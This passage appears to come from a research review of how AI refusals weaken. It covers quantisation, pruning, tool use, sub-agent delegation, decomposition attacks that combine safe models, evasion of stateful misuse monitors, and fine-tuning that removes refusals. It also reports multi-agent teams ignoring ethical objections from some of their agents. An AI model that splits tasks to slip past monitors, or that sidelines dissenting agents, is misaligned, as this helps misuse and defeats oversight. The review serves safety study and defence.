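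China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. It described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to 相's *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks in July but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. The American agencies also accept that distillation is legitimate in general, but they object to the scale, the hidden access and the breach of the American companies' terms.

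The advisory's executive summary covers stolen capabilities and doesn't discuss how readily the resulting Chinese models refuse requests. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also claimed that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards", but it published no safety tests of those companies' models.

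Part of Anthropic's claim must be true, because classifiers and account monitoring are separate from the model, and a student model can't learn them from its teacher's answers. The claim is less certain for refusals. The experiments on small models show that distillation can weaken them, but a developer can add refusal training afterwards. Anthropic itself notes that leading companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. How often a Chinese model refuses therefore depends largely on the safety training its developer gave it, and only testing that model can show how often it does.

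### Quantisation

Developers usually store each parameter of a model in 16 bits. A 4-bit copy rounds each parameter to one of 16 values, so the model is about a quarter of the size and can run on much cheaper hardware. Outsiders often make these copies with a single command, so the version that people download may not be the one the developer tested.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared quantised copies of six models with the originals. In seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved. The worst case was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The changes were smaller when measured with an automated judge, but still reached 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ.

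Copies in GGUF, a format common on home computers, did much better. In those with 5 bits or more per parameter, the refusal rate, as scored by the judge, changed by less than 3 points. The same was true of the main 4-bit version, although one of its six copies failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks. At 2 bits, the change reached 16 points.

Kaya found that quantisation can also make a model refuse more. The original 3-billion-parameter Llama complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and a 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it wasn't better at recognising harm. The small Qwen model complied more after quantisation, but only when its answer already had a compliant opening. In that test, its compliance rate, as scored by the judge, rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. A third model showed no significant change in either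 test.

These results suggest that not every disturbance weakens refusals. Kaya tested this directly by adding random errors of the same size as the rounding errors. Individual random versions moved refusals up or down by a few points, but the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the estimated effect, and making them larger increased it. The effect therefore depends on which parameters the method rounds up and which it rounds down, and that depends on both the model and the software.

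This may be why the studies disagree. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of the same Llama refused harmful requests 23 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's 4-bit copy, made with a different method and tested with jailbreaks, refused more often. Neither the number of bits nor the quality of ordinary answers reliably predicts whether a copy still refuses, so someone has to test each copy.

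### Pruning

Pruning more clearly reduces a model's skill. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) includes results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after pruning. SparseGPT deletes parameters and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate, while magnitude pruning deletes the smallest parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. The skill score is the average of five tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and mathematics.

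| Version | Successful jailbreaks | Average skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.7% | 71.2 |
| SparseGPT, 20% deleted | 9.0% | 69.5 |
| SparseGPT, 50% deleted | 17.3% | 58.1 |
| SparseGPT, two in every four deleted | 25.0% | 42.1 |
| Magnitude, 50% deleted | 5.7% | 24.6 |

Light pruning made little difference to safety. Deleting half the parameters with SparseGPT more than doubled the success rate of jailbreaks, but it also halved the model's coding score. Heavy magnitude pruning made jailbreaks less successful than on the original model, but the pruned model scored zero in coding and mathematics, so the jailbreaks probably failed because it could not give useful answers. A criminal would have little reason to choose any of the heavily pruned versions over an ordinary small model.

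Refusals could be vulnerable to pruning because they depend on a small part of the model. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes how removing a few neurons that matter for safety can undermine a model's refusals. Ordinary pruning can remove some of these neurons by accident.

### Keeping and restoring refusals

If fine-tuning leaves the refusal signal in place, a repair should take little effort. Guo and colleagues found that a small number of safety examples restored refusals in the models they had damaged. The method in *Q-realign* (2026) adjusts the rounding during quantisation to recover safety lost in earlier fine-tuning. It took less than 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card.

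Developers can also distil refusals on purpose, but copying a safe teacher's answers doesn't always work. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), the teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, and only 3.1% of jailbreaks succeeded against it. The researchers trained students on its answers to make them more resistant to jailbreaks, but the students became less safe. *SafeSteer* (2026) had more success with a teacher altered to refuse almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The students learned its safety behaviour without learning to refuse harmless requests.

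A student model's refusals may last longer if its teacher learned about safety early. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tested students of a teacher that had received safety training during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. After further fine-tuning, these students kept more of their safety than similar models with ordinary refusal training, though they didn't fully match the teacher. The study had only one such teacher, and the advantage disappeared when the fine-tuning data was heavily harmful. The method may therefore protect a small model's refusals when an honest customer fine-tunes it, but not when someone is determined to remove them.

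## Does a model that refuses in chat also refuse as a sub-agent?

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat often doesn't refuse it as a sub-agent. When researchers gave the same model matching harmful requests in chat and with tools, it usually refused less often with tools. Working under an orchestrator can weaken refusals further, because a sub-agent may not be given the purpose of the whole task.

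A sub-agent may carry out a harmful request for two separate reasons. One is that refusing in chat may not carry over to tool calls. A tool call is a short command that names a tool and the values to give it, and the surrounding software then runs it. A model that has learned to write "I can't help with that" in chat may still write the harmful command, even when it has been told the full purpose. The other reason is lost context. A sub-agent that would have refused the original request may comply because it never received that request.

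Unlike Anthropic's tests of Haiku 5.5, the studies below give a model the same request in both settings, or nearly the same one.

### The same request in chat and with tools

For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request came in three matching versions: a plain chat message, a version with tools (for example, to place a trade or change a student's grade), and a version that added jailbreak-style pressure. Among the requests that a model refused in chat, they counted how many led to a forbidden tool call in the matching version with tools.

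The figure ranged from 10% to 52% across five open-weight models with ordinary wording. The highest figure under pressure was 66%, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. Pressure mattered less than the tools did, since it raised the figure in only two of the five models. No software carried out the calls that the models wrote.

The versions with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested these changes separately. They took requests from AgentHarm, a public set of harmful agent tasks, and changed the context around them one step at a time. Telling a model it was an agent made little difference. Showing it the tools reduced refusals in all eight models, even when the instructions asked for a reply in ordinary prose. An explicit instruction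 to carry out the request reduced refusals further.

| Model | Refused in chat | Tools visible, prose requested | Instructed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4, 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Ministral 3, 8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
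| gpt-oss, 20B | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

The chat scores are a poor guide to the scores in the last column. The smaller Llama and the smaller Gemma were within a point of each other in chat but 68 points apart when instructed to act. Model size is also a poor guide, since the larger Llama kept far more of its refusals than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen and Gemma models lost more than the smaller ones. Gupta and colleagues found no pattern by size either, and the model with the smallest gap in their results was Command R, which has 7 billion parameters. An operator who wants a cheap sub-agent that refuses reliably therefore has to test the particular model with its tools attached.

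Larger commercial models have the same weakness. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models and found 219 cases in which a model refused in words but still attempted a forbidden tool call, even though its instructions stressed safety.

### How the counting changes the result

A third comparison found a much smaller effect. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that read both images and text, using requests such as a photograph of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. When the models had tools, the average share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose from 40.7% to 47.7% for open-weight models and from 22.1% to 26.3% for proprietary ones. Every model refused less often with tools, though for some the difference was only two or three percentage points.

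Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from what they measure. Takehi and colleagues used harmless tools, such as zooming in on the image or reading the text in it, and had GPT-5.2 judge the final written answer. Their study therefore measures whether using tools interferes with a later written refusal. In the other two studies, the tool call itself can be the harmful act.

Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge the chat replies, but they checked the tool calls with 20 fixed rules. The rules catch, for example, calls that ask for protected data or leave out a required approval. A model that made no call passed, whatever it wrote, which makes models that seldom use tools look safer. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls broke a rule, so its small gap mostly reflects how seldom it used tools.

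Rodríguez and colleagues also used a judge model for chat responses. When the tested model had tools, they checked whether it called the functions that the harmful task needed, so a model that tried to help but got the call wrong could appear to have refused.

The studies' rates also have different denominators. Gupta and colleagues counted only requests that the model had refused in chat, whereas the other two studies reported rates for all harmful requests. As a share of chat refusals, the net loss in Takehi and colleagues' study was about 12% for open-weight models and 5% for proprietary ones. In Rodríguez and colleagues' study it was 17% to 90%, which included the effect of an explicit order to act. The direction of the effect is well established, but a single figure such as 66% describes one model in one test.

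### Why refusals weaken

A model might make a harmful call because it no longer recognises the harm, or because it recognises the harm and acts anyway. The second explanation fits the evidence better.

Researchers can compare a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and use the difference as a signal. The signal is stronger when the activity on a new request more closely resembles the harmful pattern. Rodríguez and colleagues found that this signal separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well with tools present as in chat, but with tools it had to be much stronger before the models refused. In chat, the models refused even the requests that registered as least harmful, many of which they did not refuse when tools were present.

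Gupta and colleagues measured a similar signal and found it weaker when the models used tools than in chat, in four of the five models they tested. In all five, unsafe calls were more likely when the signal was weaker. Restoring the signal to its chat level eliminated only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models, which suggests that the weaker signal was not the only cause. In the fifth, Gemma 3, it eliminated 90%, but that model had made few unsafe calls to begin with. When an unsafe call was eliminated, the model usually made no call instead of a safer one. Stronger interventions stopped nearly all unsafe calls, but they also stopped useful ones or garbled the output.

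The format of the tool descriptions may be part of the cause. Software usually describes tools to a model in JSON, a structured format with labelled fields. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of a set of harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent. In three small models, rewriting the tool descriptions as plain text with the same information restored between half and four fifths of the lost internal separation between harmful and harmless requests. Keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense helped little. Models may learn during tool training to treat JSON descriptions as a cue to act.

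Pan and colleagues used this to build a safeguard. Before an agent starts, the same model reads the request alongside plain-text tool descriptions and decides whether the request is safe. This raised the average refusal rate on AgentHarm requests from 23.8% to 70.6% across four models, including two cheap closed ones, Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. The same check with JSON descriptions reached 45.0%, so almost half of the gain came from asking the model first. For GPT-5.4 mini, the JSON check produced more refusals than the plain-text one but handled fewer requests correctly overall.

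Takehi and colleagues suggest another cause: tool results pile up and bury the original request. The more tool calls a model made, the more often it failed to refuse requests it had refused without tools. This is weak evidence, because a model that is already complying will naturally make more calls. A second test is more convincing. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced refusal failures by 7.6% on average. The content of the tool results seemed to matter little, since a fake zoom tool that returned the same image increased refusal failures about as much as a real one.

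The instructions around a request also have a large effect. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, safety reminders reduced the gap from 25% under neutral instructions to 3% for Gemma 3, and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3. Encouraging Mistral 7B to use tools nearly doubled its gap. Cartagena and Teixeira found that the wording of the system prompt could change tool-call safety by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Safety reminders, or a check like Pan and colleagues', would be little trouble for an honest operator.

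### What a sub-agent doesn't know

A sub-agent in Claude Code or OpenAI's coding agent Codex returns only its results (*MS-Eval*, 2026), so information can be lost when it reports back as well as in the brief it receives. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a search system in which a sub-agent couldn't open a World Bank page because the site blocked robots. The sub-agent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending it back. A sub-agent's suspicions could go unreported in the same way.

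*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that delegation weakens refusals. Its 300 tasks involved operating a desktop computer. The user's instruction was always innocent, but carrying it out could lead to harm, for example through a phishing page or a malicious attachment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of tasks when it worked alone, and on 92.7% when it was a sub-agent under GPT-5. Some of the increase may come from extra steps, because the model alone had 15 per task and the pair had up to 25.

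A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of losing context. Ding and colleagues picked 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but never as a sub-agent. Sonnet caused harm in 27.9% of them when given the original instruction again, and in 79.1% when given the orchestrator's list of subtasks instead.

In this experiment, Sonnet saw the entire list of subtasks, more than a working sub-agent sees at any one time, but it still couldn't recover the missing context. Ding and colleagues asked it to infer the user's goal from the list, then gave it that inferred goal as its instruction, and it caused harm in 86.1% of the tasks. A model can therefore lose context even when no part of the plan is hidden. A detailed list may also leave it with nothing to judge. Sonnet noticed that an email was a phishing attempt when it had a general instruction about the message, but it downloaded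 and ran the attached script when the subtasks told it to.

The size of the pieces also affected how often the orchestrator refused. As orchestrator, GPT-5 refused 15 of 80 test tasks when it had to hand over the whole job at once, but only five when it split the job into two-step pieces. The sub-agent refused one or two either way. Most of the protection therefore came from the orchestrator, which a dishonest operator can replace.

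The users in Ding and colleagues' study meant no harm, so the results bear on misuse only indirectly. But models refused far more often when the researchers rewrote the same instructions to be openly malicious. A subtask list that conceals a malicious purpose would therefore remove an even stronger warning sign.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of context in teams with no attacker. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested single models and teams made up of copies of the same model on 12 business tasks that set profit or efficiency against ethics. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 produced more effective but less ethical work than Opus 4.1 alone. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did the work without considering the ethics.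 Other agents ignored the objections and stopped emailing the agents that refused to take part. Refusals by the single model explained only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores, so most of it came from what the teams proposed.

Not every model shows this loss. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethical gap almost disappeared in the consulting tasks and in one about treating sepsis, but it was as large as before in a task about recommending news. The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested showed no overall gap. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, spread harmful requests across files and sub-agents and tested five models under 11 conditions. The effect varied greatly between models, and one model's safeguards held in every condition.

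### The software around the model

An agent's software, often called a harness, supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory and controls how many times the model is called. Changing the harness can change how safe the model is without changing its weights. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put four GPT models into five harnesses built for chemistry and biomedical research. They sent each combination 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more harmful, first as written and then with an automated attack that kept rewording the request in response to the model's answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in three attempts.

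| Model | As written, model alone | As written, with a harness | Under attack, model alone | Under attack, with a harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2–72% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4–50% | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10% | 8–28% | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 2–4% | 2% | 8–30% |

For requests as written, the result depended mostly on the harness. The DrugAgent harness produced the highest figure in each of the first three rows, while STELLA left the models about as safe as they were alone or slightly safer. Under attack, every harness made the three newer models less safe. With GPT-5.2, one harness lowered the success rate by 20 points and two raised it by the same amount.

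GPT-6 Luna, the newest model and a cheap one, gave the fewest harmful answers in a harness. The judges rarely considered its answers harmful, even though it explicitly refused only 46% of the requests as written on its own and under 9% in DrugAgent. Many of the answers that were neither refusals nor harmful may have been incomplete or wrong. If so, a model that refused as rarely but knew more chemistry would be more dangerous, and a study that counted only refusals would rank these systems very differently from one that counted harmful answers.

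Lee and colleagues couldn't identify which part of a harness makes the attack more likely to succeed. In two harnesses, switching off the tools or the memory changed the attack's success rate by at most six percentage points, far less than adding the harness had. The instructions and the repeated calls to the model remain possible causes, but the parts depend on each other too closely for a simple test to separate their effects.

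### Cheap and flagship models in the same role

These experiments provide little evidence on whether a cheap sub-agent refuses less often than a flagship would in its place. Answering that would require comparing a cheap and an expensive model of the same generation, with the same orchestrator and the same harmful brief. Ding and colleagues used the mid-priced Sonnet as their main sub-agent. Shen and colleagues built each team from a single model. Lee and colleagues' cheap models were newer than their more expensive ones, so price and generation changed together.

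Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, came closest to testing this, but they measured whether agents were fooled, not whether they refused. In Claude Code and Codex, they planted a forged record among files that a sub-agent had to search. When the sub-agent was of the same tier as the orchestrator, the system was almost never fooled by forgeries that the orchestrator could catch by itself, but it was fooled far more often when the sub-agent was cheaper. Cheap models could well be worse at spotting a harmful purpose too, since that also requires noticing that something is wrong. But a model can also notice a harmful purpose and help anyway, which this experiment can't detect.

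The choice of models is another limitation. Gupta and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025, and all except the 70-billion-parameter Llama are much smaller than current cheap models such as GLM-5.3-Flash. Rodríguez and colleagues tested newer models but switched off their reasoning modes where they could. A model that reasons before it acts might refuse more often, or its reasoning might lead it to justify helping.

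Most of the experiments also left out classifiers and account monitoring, so for Haiku or Luna the results cover only one layer of protection. A classifier that reads a sub-agent's brief gets the same fragment of the task as the sub-agent, and that fragment may look harmless.

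## Can models that are each safe be combined to do harm?

Models that are each safe can be combined to do harm if the harmful job has a hard part that looks harmless. A person can send that part to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and send the harmful part, if it is easy, to a weak model that refuses nothing. Researchers call this task decomposition. The person hides the job's purpose deliberately, whereas in Ding and colleagues' experiments sub-agents lost sight of a task's purpose by accident. The models may also belong to different companies that can't see each other's traffic.

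*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), presented at the ICML conference in 2025, argues that models that are each safe can be combined to do harm. In the scheme it describes, the strong model never writes anything harmful, so even perfect refusal training wouldn't prevent the misuse. Developers had reasoned that only the most capable models, which have the strongest refusal training, can do complex harmful work. Jones and colleagues objected that this treats each model as if it were the only one available.

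### An invented example

In this example, whose numbers are invented, a harmful job has a hard, harmless part and an easy, harmful part, and it fails unless both succeed. A strong model gets 90% of the hard parts right but does only 1% of the harmful ones, because it refuses the rest. A weak model refuses nothing and gets 90% of the harmful parts right, but only 5% of the hard ones. A tester passes any model that completes fewer than 5% of whole jobs.

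| Who does the work | Hard, harmless part | Easy, harmful part | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Weak model alone | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Strong model for the hard part, weak model for the easy part | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Each model passes the test on its own, but together they complete 81% of the jobs. If the developer retrained the strong model to refuse every harmful request, its own score would fall to zero, but the pair's would stay at 81% because the strong model does only the harmless part of each job. To lower the pair's score, the developer would have to make the strong model refuse harmless requests that honest customers also make.

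The example assumes that the job splits cleanly into parts and that nothing goes wrong when the weak model uses the strong model's work. Real jobs fit these assumptions less well, and measured success rates are lower.

### What Jones and colleagues found

Jones and colleagues tested four tasks: writing code with a deliberate security flaw, writing hacking scripts, making explicit images, and writing tweets to turn particular people against a politician. A person chose how to divide the work for the code and the images, while the weak model chose for the scripts and the tweets.

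The researchers also had single models do the divided tasks alone, to check that the gain came from combining two models. The table gives each single model's better score from two approaches, doing the task whole or doing it in parts.

| Task | Weak model | Strong model | Weak alone | Strong alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2, 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
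| Flawed code | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images, three sets | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2–12% | 0–1% | 14–54% |

Some pairs did poorly. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, paired with Opus, had a success rate of only 4.0% on the flawed-code task, probably because it struggled even with the easy part. Mixtral did no better on that task with Claude 3 Haiku, the cheapest Claude of its generation, than alone. Success generally rose when either model improved, so Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow.

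These models are now old and far less capable than today's cheap models. GPT-4 judged the code and the scripts, and it also simulated the people the tweets were meant to sway, so the tweet results are weak evidence of real persuasion. Later researchers found that newer models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, didn't refuse the paper's example tasks, so an attacker using those models wouldn't need to disguise the requests.

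### Questions that are both refused and hard

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) made that last criticism in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* and built a test to address it, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity to make them more dangerous. From several thousand results, they kept the questions where three capable models agreed on the answer, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused to answer, and small open-weight models were wrong at least four times in five. This left 50 biology questions and 15 on cybersecurity, about 1% of the total. The answer key is only what the three models agreed on, so some of its answers may be wrong.

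The researchers then used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to turn each biology question into milder ones, send these to a strong model, and choose a final answer from the replies. They compared this method with asking the strong model directly and with several jailbreaks.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split with the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
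| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting questions into milder ones beat jailbreaks by the widest margin with GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. But the rise in accuracy from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates how much GPT-5 helped, because refusals count as wrong answers and guessing scores about 25%. The small model, Qwen, scored about 28% to 33% when it answered the milder questions itself, so GPT-5's answers added roughly 20 percentage points for someone who already had Qwen.

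Safety training still led GPT-5 to refuse many of the pieces, and it answered only 48.3% of these milder questions. Splitting lowered the score on questions that strong models don't refuse, so the gain on refused questions came from the strong model's knowledge and not simply from working in steps. The gain was smaller in cybersecurity, where the strong models refused less to begin with.

### Agents

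Newer work tests agents rather than question answering. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) used a set of difficult security exercises. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved none of them alone. When it directed GPT-5.2 sub-agents that weren't told the full purpose, the system solved 36.7% to 40.0%.

Here the cheaper model is the orchestrator, unlike in pipelines designed to save money, because it will accept the whole job. This setup therefore lacks the orchestrator's refusals, which provided most of the protection in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

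For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) wrote 253 harmful agent tasks, including financial crime and data theft. Leading agents often refused the whole tasks but seldom refused the smaller steps they were split into. Three classifiers, shown one step at a time, rated about 97% of the steps harmless. But Kothamasu and colleagues designed the tasks to split into harmless steps, so the figure doesn't show how many real crimes could be split this way.

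### Monitoring that remembers

If each piece looks harmless, a monitor has to consider several together. A stateful monitor does this by keeping a record of earlier requests.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built a version that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a model read them as a group. They scored it by how often it ranks a harmful user above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding this memory raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the reader, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller classifier that they had trained on such attacks.

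Even with memory, between 81% and 87% of the monitor's flags were false when it was set to catch 90% of the harmful cases. Without memory, 99.7% of flags were false when one request in 1,000 was harmful. Memory therefore makes the list of flagged accounts short enough to be worth checking, but a company that suspended every account on it would mostly punish innocent people.

Monitors also have to flag misuse in time, because a company can't recall stolen data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on simulated conversations in which a user splits a harmful task over several messages. Most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of these conversations when allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless ones. But even the best monitor raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only about half of cases.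 Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparation that caused no harm. An early flag can still prevent the crime, but it gives the company little justification for a block. Most monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused as soon as harm appeared. At a 10% false alarm rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would get 100,000 false flags from them.

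A user can also spread the pieces over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues designed their monitor for this case. It groups similar requests from all users, and when a group looks suspicious enough, a model reads its requests together. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while blocking 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor without memory caught 55% at the same rate of false blocks. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every attack. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt under different accounts.

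### What the provider can't see

Each of these monitors covers only one company's traffic. If the weak model runs on a private machine, the company that sells the strong one sees neither the harmful part nor the parts being combined. It has to infer the purpose from the harmless requests alone.

How well a monitor can detect misuse across a series of requests depends on the task. The milder biology questions in *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* stayed close to a dangerous subject, so a monitor might reasonably flag a run of them. In Jones and colleagues' code task, Claude received only ordinary programming exercises. Even a monitor with a complete record of those requests would find nothing suspicious, since thousands of students and engineers ask for the same things. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, conclude that when a provider can't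 link the accounts involved, it needs evidence from outside the requests, such as verified identity, payment records or limits on use.

Such evidence has helped in practice. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that spies had divided an operation into innocent-looking tasks for Claude, and that it had connected the sessions and banned the accounts. But Anthropic caught the operation after it had begun, and could see much of the work because Claude was doing it.

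### When the weak model catches up

The argument holds only if the weak model can't do the hard part. If the weak model in the invented example could do 90% of the hard parts, it would complete 81% of the jobs alone, and the strong model would add nothing.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues saw this when they replaced the small Qwen model with much larger open-weight ones. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the biology questions both alone and with help from GPT-5, but 85% with help from Gemini 2.5. Llama 3.1 405B gained far more, going from 34% to 71% with GPT-5, but partly because it had refused some questions when asked directly. Someone who removed its refusals might have got much of that gain without GPT-5.

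Cheap open-weight models have improved much since. GLM-5.3-Flash scores almost as well as Claude Opus 5.5 on long programming tasks, so for many such jobs a person with an altered copy may have little use for a second model. Splitting tasks matters less in those cases, but only because one unguarded model can do all the work. Combining models still matters for jobs at the limit of what the best closed models can do, and that limit keeps moving. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that a hosted model can also add speed or better tools, even if the person already has an equally capable one at home.

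Training on harmless answers can also make the weak model permanently more capable. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight Llama model, with its refusals already removed, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers about harmless chemistry. This closed about 39% of the performance gap between the Llama model and a jailbroken Claude on eight tasks about chemical weapons. Once trained, the Llama model no longer needed Claude, so Anthropic had no further requests to monitor. The gain was larger when a stronger model supplied the answers and when there was more training data.

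The 39% figure comes from written answers that another model scored, and that model agreed with human experts on 88% of comparisons. The figure doesn't show that anyone could make a weapon. Training on harmful answers worked even better, so Claude's safeguards did provide some protection.

### How much this adds to a search engine

A harmless answer gives an attacker little help if a search engine could supply the same facts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues open with the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The case shows that people do split a plan into ordinary questions, but a search engine could have answered the one about fireworks.

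The experiments provide less evidence about what a person could do with web search than about what weak models can do alone. Jones and colleagues compared their pairs of models with single models, not with a person using the web. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues note that most older safety tests can be solved with web searches or an unguarded open-weight model, but their own filter removed only the questions that weak models could answer, so some of the remaining 50 may be easy to look up. The gain of roughly 20 points from GPT-5 is therefore an upper estimate of its value to someone who can also search well.

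Specialised help seems harder to replace. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiment, training on general science or engineering gave much less benefit than training on closely related chemistry, which suggests that the benefit depends on detailed answers about neighbouring subjects. Agents are only partly comparable to search engines, because the GPT-5.2 sub-agents in the security exercises ran programs and worked through the results, while a search engine only supplies facts.

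### Lighter safeguards on weaker models

Developers justify lighter safeguards on a model such as Haiku 5.5 by citing its low scores on complete attacks, but an attacker may need the model only for the easier steps.

Combining models works less often when the cheap one refuses. On the flawed-code task, Opus paired with Claude 3 Haiku succeeded only 4.0% of the time, because Haiku nearly always refused, while Opus paired with Mistral 7B succeeded 49.7% of the time. But Haiku's refusals gave little protection, since an attacker could download Mistral for free and use it instead.

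So Haiku doesn't necessarily need the same safeguards as Opus. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unguarded Haiku could do 95% of the easy parts and a free open-weight model could do 90%. Removing Haiku's safeguards would raise the pair's success rate from 81% to 85.5%. Honest customers might reasonably object to heavy restrictions that prevent so little. If no open-weight model could do the easy parts, the same restrictions would prevent almost all of the harm.

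A developer should therefore measure how much a model adds to the best combination that people could assemble without it. By that measure, the strong model usually deserves more attention than the weak one, because attackers have fewer substitutes for it. The amount a model adds also changes whenever another company releases a model, so Jones and colleagues want developers to keep testing for as long as a model is in use. If a new model makes Haiku dangerous in combination, Anthropic can tighten Haiku's safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do the same for copies that people have already downloaded.

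## How are refusals removed from a model on purpose?

People remove refusals mainly by training the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests or by editing its weights to erase an internal signal that refusal depends on. Both methods work because refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. Both are cheap, and the altered model usually keeps most of its ability.

Both methods require access to the weights or to a service that fine-tunes them. With an open-weight model, one person can remove the refusals and anyone else can download the modified model.

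### Training on harmful examples

Qi's group had found that a few harmful examples could weaken a model's refusals. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) also weakened the refusals of Llama 2-Chat 70B, which was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. They trained it on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which were largely machine-generated, using a single graphics processor. Generating the examples and training the model cost less than $200 in total.

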